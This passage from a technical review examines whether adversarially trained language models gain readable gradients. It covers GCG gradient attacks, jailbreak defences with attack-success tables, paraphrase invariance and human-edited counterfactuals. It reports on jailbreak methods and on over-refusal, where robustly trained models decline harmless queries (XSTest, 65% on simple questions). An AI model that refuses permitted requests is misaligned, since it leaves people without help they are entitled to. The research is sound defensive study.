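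The successful GCG strings remained gibberish. Measured with a separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, the original beginnings had a perplexity of about 44. The attack strings had a perplexity of 17,344 with ordinary training and between 8,322 and 12,345 with the new variants. Every variant lowered the perplexity, but not nearly enough to make the strings readable. Some strings contained relevant words, such as one that included "park" twice for a continuation beginning "In the middle of the park is". But the continuation already contains that word, and strings found for the ordinary model also contained occasional words from the original text.

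The abstract of the later version, *Inverse Language Modeling Towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2026), describes the result as an approximation of plausible inputs and no longer claims to reconstruct prompts exactly.

### The variant that GCG could not break

BERT-like training on raw gradients reduced GCG's success rate to 0.8%. This surprised Gabrielli and colleagues enough that they repeated the experiment from the start of training, and got the same result. They suspect the model may be truly robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, but say the finding needs further investigation.

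A model can also defeat such an attack through gradient masking, where its gradients mislead the search but it remains just as vulnerable to strings found in other ways. The training may cause this, because it makes the missing token the one with the largest entry in the gradient of the loss. A large positive entry means that, by the linear estimate, inserting the token would raise the loss. But the missing token usually makes the continuation easier to predict, so inserting it should lower the loss. Unless the learned rescaling reverses the sign, the model has learned gradients that point the wrong way. GCG shortlists the tokens with the largest estimated drop in loss, so it would then discard the ones that fit best.

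The other two raw-gradient variants share this sign, and GCG still succeeded against them more than 80% of the time. But Identity trains only the entry for the token already present, and Inv-First trains only one position. BERT-like training affects the ranking of possible replacements throughout the text, which GCG uses. It is unclear how far this effect extends from blank markers to the real tokens that GCG replaces.

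The few successful attacks on this model fit the same explanation. They lowered the loss by 3.01 on average, more than for any other variant and more than the 2.31 for ordinary training. So effective nonsense strings exist for this model, but the gradient may fail to lead GCG to them. With so few successes, though, the average could easily be unrepresentative.

An attack that doesn't use gradients would show whether the robustness is real. With 2,048 tokens, trying every single-token change to a 15-token beginning takes 30,705 runs of a three-layer model, which is feasible. One could also take the strings that worked on the ordinary model and test them on the one trained to have aligned gradients. Gabrielli and colleagues included a gradient-free attack in their DistilBERT trial, but they report none for the main study. Even if the robustness is real, a reconstruction score of 2.8% gives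 no reason to think that readable gradients caused it.

### Whether robust training makes gradients readable unprompted

Early studies of text examined whether adversarial training improves explanations of a model's decisions, as it improves the gradients of image classifiers. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) trained BERT to withstand word substitutions and then used LIME, which estimates each word's importance by perturbing the text and fitting a simple linear model to the results. On three collections of reviews and similar texts, deleting the ten highest-ranked words lowered the adversarially trained model's confidence more than the ordinary model's. The effect was smaller for RoBERTa, a related model. However, LIME doesn't use gradients, and the test measures whether the ranking is faithful to the model, not whether people can understand it.

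*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) argues, less optimistically, that ordinary adversarial training can leave a model relying on different words before and after an attack, even when its prediction stays the same. It proposes an extra training term to keep the important words consistent. If the argument is right, robustness to word swaps doesn't by itself produce stable explanations.

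Training on substituted words differs from adversarial training on images because every training example is real text, such as a typo a person might make. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is why adversarial training often improves a language model's accuracy but usually reduces an image classifier's. To imitate the effect in images, the researchers converted pictures into sequences of "visual words" and chose perturbations that changed those words. Training a ResNet-50 this way raised its accuracy under a simple attack from 12.19% to 30.66% and slightly raised its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. For text, such training constrains the model's output only at real tokens, but the gradient also depends on how the output changes between them.

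Continuous adversarial training does act between tokens, because it perturbs the embeddings. Researchers now use it to protect language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ -\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb E\bigl[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr].$$

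Here $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful request $x$, $y$ is a harmful answer and $\tilde y$ is a safe one. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as probable as possible while moving each embedding by no more than $\epsilon$. The model learns to prefer the safe answer despite this perturbation. The last term uses ordinary instructions $x'$ and answers $y'$ to keep the model useful, and $\alpha$ balances the two goals.

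The search for $\delta^*$ works just as it does for images, but the model learns a narrower task. An image classifier must keep choosing the right category from ten or a thousand, while the language model only has to refuse one kind of input. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this training treats prompts as triggers and doesn't require the perturbation to preserve their meaning. At best, the gradients would probably show what separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

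Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Llama-3-8B. In the table, "inpainting" is an attack in which a diffusion language model writes natural-sounding prompts to match a harmful answer. The last column shows how often the model complies on XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Training | GCG success | Inpainting success | Success of at least one attack | Compliance on XSTest |
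|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Inpainted prompts | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training a language model on perturbed embeddings blocked most of GCG's strings, which are usually gibberish, but barely helped against natural prompts. The trained model superficially resembles the image classifiers with the most recognisable gradients, which mostly ignore unnatural changes but respond to natural ones. Unlike those classifiers, though, the language model makes a mistake when it responds differently to a natural rewording, because the request is still harmful. This pattern is a good reason to examine the model's gradients, but it isn't evidence of what they would look like.

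There are also reasons to expect little. Training against very small perturbations rewards flat responses. Hu and colleagues avoided this by setting $\epsilon$ to infinity, so that only the number of search steps limited the attack. But an unbounded perturbation can turn a harmful word into something closer to a harmless one, and the model is still trained to refuse. This may partly explain why compliance dropped on XSTest.

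*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this problem. Its method gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack in the evaluation but scored only 65% on 40 simple harmless queries. A model that refused everything would resist all jailbreaks, but its gradients would be uninformative, much like those of excessively robust image classifiers.

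All three studies from 2026 measure attack success and performance on ordinary tasks, but none tests whether the gradients are readable, so they neither support nor contradict a text version of the image finding. The closest direct evidence is still the handful of unreadable perturbations that Sato and colleagues published in 2018, which came from a much smaller network.

A direct test would now be fairly easy, because Hu and colleagues have released their code and models. One could take a harmful request, let $F$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a harmful answer, and rank the vocabulary by its substitution scores at each word. If the gradient were readable, the top-ranked substitutions for making a refusal less likely in "how do I build a bomb" would replace "bomb" with words such as "shed". Comparing models with and without each kind of training would show whether resistance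 to perturbed embeddings, resistance to natural prompts or neither makes the lists more sensible.

Such a comparison would need to separate changes in the network from changes in its embedding matrix. Fu and Wang proved, for a simplified model that solves regression problems, that the bound on its error under attack shrinks as training allows larger perturbations of the embeddings. Their proof treats inputs as continuous vectors, so it doesn't address the gaps between tokens. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much the matrix stretches different directions. They therefore added a penalty that makes these values more equal, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models. The ranking of tokens also depends on this matrix, so the penalty could change which tokens rank highest even if the gradient at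 the embedding stayed the same.

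## Human studies of paraphrases and meaning-changing edits

Another proposal defines the text analogue by how an edit changes a text's meaning, without using embeddings. Readers can then judge both the original and the edited text, which they can't do for a point between two token embeddings. A model that gives the same output for every rewording is robust, but robustness is different from having aligned gradients. The closer counterpart to aligned gradients is a model whose output changes when readers' judgements would, and in the same direction.

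### Paraphrases in place of small pixel changes

For text, the obvious substitute for the permitted set $\Delta$ of pixel changes is the set $S(x)$ of texts that result from meaning-preserving edits of $x$, which are changes of wording that readers judge to leave the relevant meaning intact. The training objective then becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(x',y;\theta)\right].$$

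Which parts of the meaning are relevant depends on the task. A change to the director's name in a film review matters for answering questions about the film, but not for classifying the review as favourable or unfavourable.

For images, a computer can verify that no pixel value has moved by more than 8 steps, and viewers hardly ever see a different object after such a change. Text has no comparable rule. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases with no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Whether two sentences are paraphrases can also depend on context. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" unless the speaker belongs to a sports club.

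A small enough norm ball around an image contains no pictures of a different object, but limiting the number of changed words can't exclude every edit that changes a text's meaning. The set of edits $S(x)$ can therefore replace the norm ball only if readers agree that its edits preserve the meaning.

### Whether readers accept the edits

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with nine published attacks on sentiment classifiers for film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. Each attack replaces words until the classifier's prediction changes, and is supposed to preserve the text's meaning.

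Then 378 adults judged over 3,000 original and altered texts. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also rated how well altered texts preserved the meaning of their originals, from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

| Attack | Participants gave the original label | Participants suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
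| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Participants gave texts altered by BAE and CLARE their original label only slightly more often than chance. Much of the reason is probably that both attacks use a language model to propose words that fit the context, and words with opposite meanings can fit equally well, as "brilliant" and "dull" do in "a [blank] film". Participants also identified 45% of the altered words in texts they found suspicious, without knowing how many there were.

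The number of altered words didn't correlate with whether participants gave the original label, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. Limiting the number of altered words apparently would not have preserved the label the way limiting the size of the perturbation does in images.

These results also suggest that the usual count of model failures may be too high. Every altered text in the study had switched a classifier from the right answer to the wrong one, and there were only two possible answers, so a participant who gave an altered text the opposite of its official label agreed with the classifier. This happened in 28% of judgements, or about 17% after subtracting the rate at which participants disagreed with the official label of unaltered texts. In those cases, the classifier may have responded to the edit much as a reader would, even though its response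 was counted as an error.

The study covered English texts of up to 50 words and attacks that only replace words. Paraphrases that rewrite a whole sentence might preserve its meaning better.

### Paraphrase invariance in language models

A model is paraphrase-invariant if it gives the same output for different wordings of the same content. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this property in 13 language models, using questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or that failed either of two automatic checks for matching meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them to match in meaning, depending on which test the questions came from.

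Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points between wordings, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B was right on 16.9% of questions, both in their original wording and when the researchers counted its most common result across all wordings of each question. The two results differed on 23.1% of questions, but correct answers gained on some offset those lost on others. A smaller Qwen model had conflicting results across wordings on nearly half of the arithmetic problems.

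Larger Qwen models were more consistent, as were those that reasoned at length before answering. *RoParQ* (2025) found the same trend with size, and also found that training on paraphrases could make small models as consistent as much larger ones. The 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 are probably more consistent.

More recent evidence is mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which models choose what to protect, for example when rain starts falling on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers trained a paraphraser to make a small model answer factual questions wrongly, and its paraphrases also caused errors in larger models. The stronger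 models coped better with any single paraphrase but still often failed on at least one of several.

The difference in method may explain much of this contrast. Image robustness is judged against the worst permitted perturbation, and a paraphraser trained to cause errors comes closer to finding the worst wording than ordinary rewriting does.

### Invariance without alignment

Suppose that readers agree completely about which texts belong in $S(x)$. Paraphrase invariance then requires

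$$F(x')\approx F(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x).$$

This condition specifies when the output should stay the same. An aligned gradient shows which changes affect the output, and people recognise that those changes should affect it. A model that gives every text the same score satisfies the condition, but its gradient and all its substitution scores are zero, so it shows no alignment.

Some real models come close to this extreme. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Faghih and colleagues found that results varied across wordings for only 4.2% of questions with Llama-3.1 8B and 5.0% with Qwen-2.5 7B. But each model answered less than 1% of the original questions correctly, and on a subset of the test they declined to answer 95.3% and 97.2% of the questions. GPT-4.1's results varied for 29.7% of questions, but it answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly. *On Robustness and Reliability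 of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern among models with up to 15 billion parameters, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate (correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (correlation of 0.79).

For images, a theorem by Srinivas and colleagues shows that if a classifier ignores changes that move a picture off the surface of natural pictures, its gradient must run along that surface. Substitution scores for text don't allow a similar inference, because each swap has its own score. A model that ignores every paraphrase of "a dreadful film" could still give almost any score to "a splendid film".

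*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested whether training a model for invariance also makes it respond to changes that should alter its answer. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The synonym attack searches for word replacements that change the model's answer but should leave the correct answer the same. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, which should change the correct answer, and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. In a related task, detecting duplicate questions, BERT classified a question about the "sameness" of analogue and digital systems as a duplicate of one about their difference, with 97.6% confidence.

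| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | Adversarial word swaps (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Synonyms and antonyms (BAT) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial word swaps (A2T) | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
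| RoBERTa | Random synonyms (SAFER) | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Synonyms and antonyms (BAT) | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER reduced the success of synonym attacks by more than two thirds, but made both models less sensitive to antonyms. This may be partly because SAFER took synonyms from each word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. Such vectors often place opposites close together because opposites occur in similar contexts, so SAFER may have directly trained the models to be insensitive to some antonyms. A2T made synonym attacks less successful with hardly any effect on antonym attacks, which shows that the harm is avoidable, but it did not make the models more sensitive to antonyms either.

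Chen and colleagues designed BAT, which trains a model to represent a text similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. BAT improved both results, though it protected less against synonym attacks than SAFER did.

Some of the apparent failures on antonyms may be correct answers. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "the weather is great" with "the weather is bad" does not change the conclusion if the sentence still recommends going out. They also cite work that found a similar trade-off in images, where training against small perturbations can make a classifier miss small changes that alter what the picture shows. So the trade-off is not evidence that text differs from images.

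### Edits that should change the output

A label-changing edit is a small change of wording that would lead readers to give the text a different label. Agreement on such edits includes agreement on which changes matter, which is what aligned gradients show, and on the direction in which those changes should move the output.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to edit about 2,500 IMDB reviews to reverse their verdicts, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker made it favourable by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and 3 with 8. Other workers added sarcasm, for instance by putting "realistic" in quotation marks.

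Kaushik and colleagues then tested classifiers trained on 1,707 of the original reviews. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 80.0% on original reviews to 51.0% on edited ones. The accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, which processes text in both directions, fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, while BERT's fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

Each edited review has the opposite label from its original, so a classifier that ignored the edits would get exactly one of each pair right. Given its accuracy on each version, BERT must have got both right, and so followed the edit, in at least 69.6% of pairs (87.4 + 82.2 − 100). For the Bi-LSTM, the share is between 35.0% and 55.7%. A classifier can therefore be accurate on ordinary reviews but often disagree with people about which changes matter.

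People also disagree about which words to change. When two workers edited the same review, an average of 25.5% of the changes made by either worker were made by both. In the longest reviews, the average was only 16.2%. There is therefore no single human edit to compare a gradient with. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that editors who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the features that matter, so a model that responds to a feature no editor changed is not necessarily wrong.

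Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, started from the model instead. Their method searches for a small, fluent edit that changes a classifier's answer:

1. It computes the gradient at each token's embedding and adds up the absolute values of its entries.
2. It blanks out the tokens with the largest totals.
3. T5, a language model that has practised filling such gaps to suit a given label, proposes replacements for the opposite label.
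4. It runs the classifier on the proposals, and varies how much text it blanks out to find a small edit that works.

On IMDB reviews, MiCE changed a RoBERTa classifier's prediction every time, with edits averaging 17.3% of the review's length. That average rose to 25.7% when T5, which writes the replacements, was trained to fill randomly chosen gaps instead of gaps chosen by the gradient. The gradient therefore helps to locate the words that matter, which supports the highlighting sense of alignment. But MiCE uses only the gradient's size, and T5 is given the target label. As with a fluency term, readable replacements are not evidence that the classifier's own gradient is readable.

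Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with human editors on 76 reviews and found that it changed about 30% of the words that the people had changed. The 25.5% overlap between two workers' edits in Kaushik and colleagues' study means that each worker changed about 41% of the words that the other had changed, if the edits were of equal size. The reviews and the exact measures differ, but this rough comparison suggests that MiCE's edits resemble a person's somewhat less than another person's would.

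A more serious difference appears in a long, warm review of a film set in the Second World War. MiCE changed only the final "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier's answer switched from positive to negative. Ratings were also among the tokens that MiCE changed unusually often in its smallest edits. Readers would agree that a lower rating makes a review less favourable, but most would probably still call this one positive. The classifier's response moved in the right direction but much too far. A test of agreement therefore also needs to compare the size of the changes, which exact substitution scores make possible.

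Researchers now also ask language models to write meaning-changing edits. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives an example in which a model rewrote a mathematics problem so that the answer would be 25, then solved its own version and got 26. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends testing each edit in a fresh conversation, because a model's earlier prediction can influence its next one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures whether an edit changes the model's prediction, how small the edit is, and how much it overlaps with passages that people marked as evidence. These measures come close to a full test of agreement, but they assess a model's account of itself as well as its response to edits.

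### Sentences on which two models disagree

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, compared nine models with people more directly, using the probability each model assigned to a whole sentence. The models ranged from a table of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2. The test used controversial sentence pairs, in which one model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another assigns a higher probability to the second, so at least one of the two models must differ from human judgement.

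To construct a pair, they started from a natural sentence $n$ of eight words and replaced one word at a time to find

$$\min_s\ \log p_A(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_B(s)\ge\log p_B(n).$$

The resulting sentence is much less probable than the original under model $A$, but at least as probable under model $B$. Repeating the search with the models' roles reversed gives a second sentence, and the two form a controversial pair. Golan and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

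On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, all nine models predicted people's choices about equally well, even the word-pair table. On the constructed pairs, the three simplest models did worse than chance, while GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, did best. Every model except GPT-2 predicted a participant's choices significantly worse than the majority view of the other participants did. GPT-2 also agreed best with people across the whole experiment.

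When people compared the edited sentences with the originals, however, every model predicted their choices worse than chance on the edits it had accepted. For example, RoBERTa gave "This is why I will never kiss boys" a slightly higher probability than the original, "This is why I will never understand boys", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the original. When the search kept a sentence probable under GPT-2 but made it improbable under the word-pair table, people preferred the edited version in only 22 of 100 pairs.

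People usually agreed with a model that gave an edited sentence a lower probability than the original, but this is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Each comparison involved one model that accepted the edit and one that rejected it, so people who disagreed with one model had to agree with the other. Most changes to a natural sentence also make it less natural, so a rule that always preferred the original would often have matched people's choices.

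The experiment tests which sentences people find likely, so it is closer to the concrete score than to a classifier's gradient. Golan and colleagues suggest using the same method to find texts on which two sentiment classifiers disagree. This would test agreement about categories. Reznik and colleagues later did something similar with robust image classifiers.

### Whether these tests still concern gradients

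A critic could object that the human tests no longer involve gradients. Checking whether a classifier follows human edits measures whether its behaviour agrees with people's, and a sufficiently capable model might do well whatever its gradients look like. A model's exact substitution scores could match readers' expectations perfectly while its gradient was unreadable, because the gradient also depends on how the network behaves between token embeddings.

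Defenders can reply that the image finding mattered because it showed agreement about local changes. An image gradient summarises the effects of many small changes, and people recognised the changes with the largest effects. On this view, the gradient was only a convenient way to find those changes. The difference $F(x')-F(x)$ for a label-changing edit measures the same kind of effect for a change that can't be made arbitrarily small.

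The reply works better for edits found by searching a model than for edits written by people. An image gradient selects one direction out of thousands, so a recognisable result is unlikely to arise by chance. When a person writes the edit, the test shows only whether the model's output changes to match, and it may miss changes that people wouldn't think of making, such as altering only the rating in a long review.

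The image finding also linked robustness to alignment, since adversarial training made gradients recognisable even though it wasn't designed to. The equivalent for text would be that training for paraphrase invariance improves agreement on label-changing edits. Chen and colleagues found that A2T did not improve this agreement and SAFER reduced it. However, both methods swap individual words, and the models date from 2018 and 2019, so training on full paraphrases could have a different effect on newer models.

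Human edits can also improve gradients directly. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews gave large positive weights to words such as "romantic" and "will", and large negative weights to words such as "horror" and "script". Workers kept these words when they reversed a review's verdict, so the words appeared in both favourable and unfavourable versions. Training on both versions together removed them from the strongest predictors, which should make the weights easier for a person to understand.

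Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. They trained the gradient to point in the direction of $x^*-x$, where $x$ is the vector for a text and $x^*$ is the vector for its human-edited version, using the same cosine penalty that Ganz and colleagues later used for images. This improved results on test data that differed from the training data, both for classifying sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

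Teney and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that the two vectors are close enough for the linear estimate to be accurate. That is doubtful for text, because the change from "worst" to "wildest" cannot be made smaller. The vectors also come from a text encoder, which has already combined the words into more abstract features, so the trained gradient has no word-by-word entries for a person to read. Gabrielli and colleagues' trial on sentence vectors had the same limitation.
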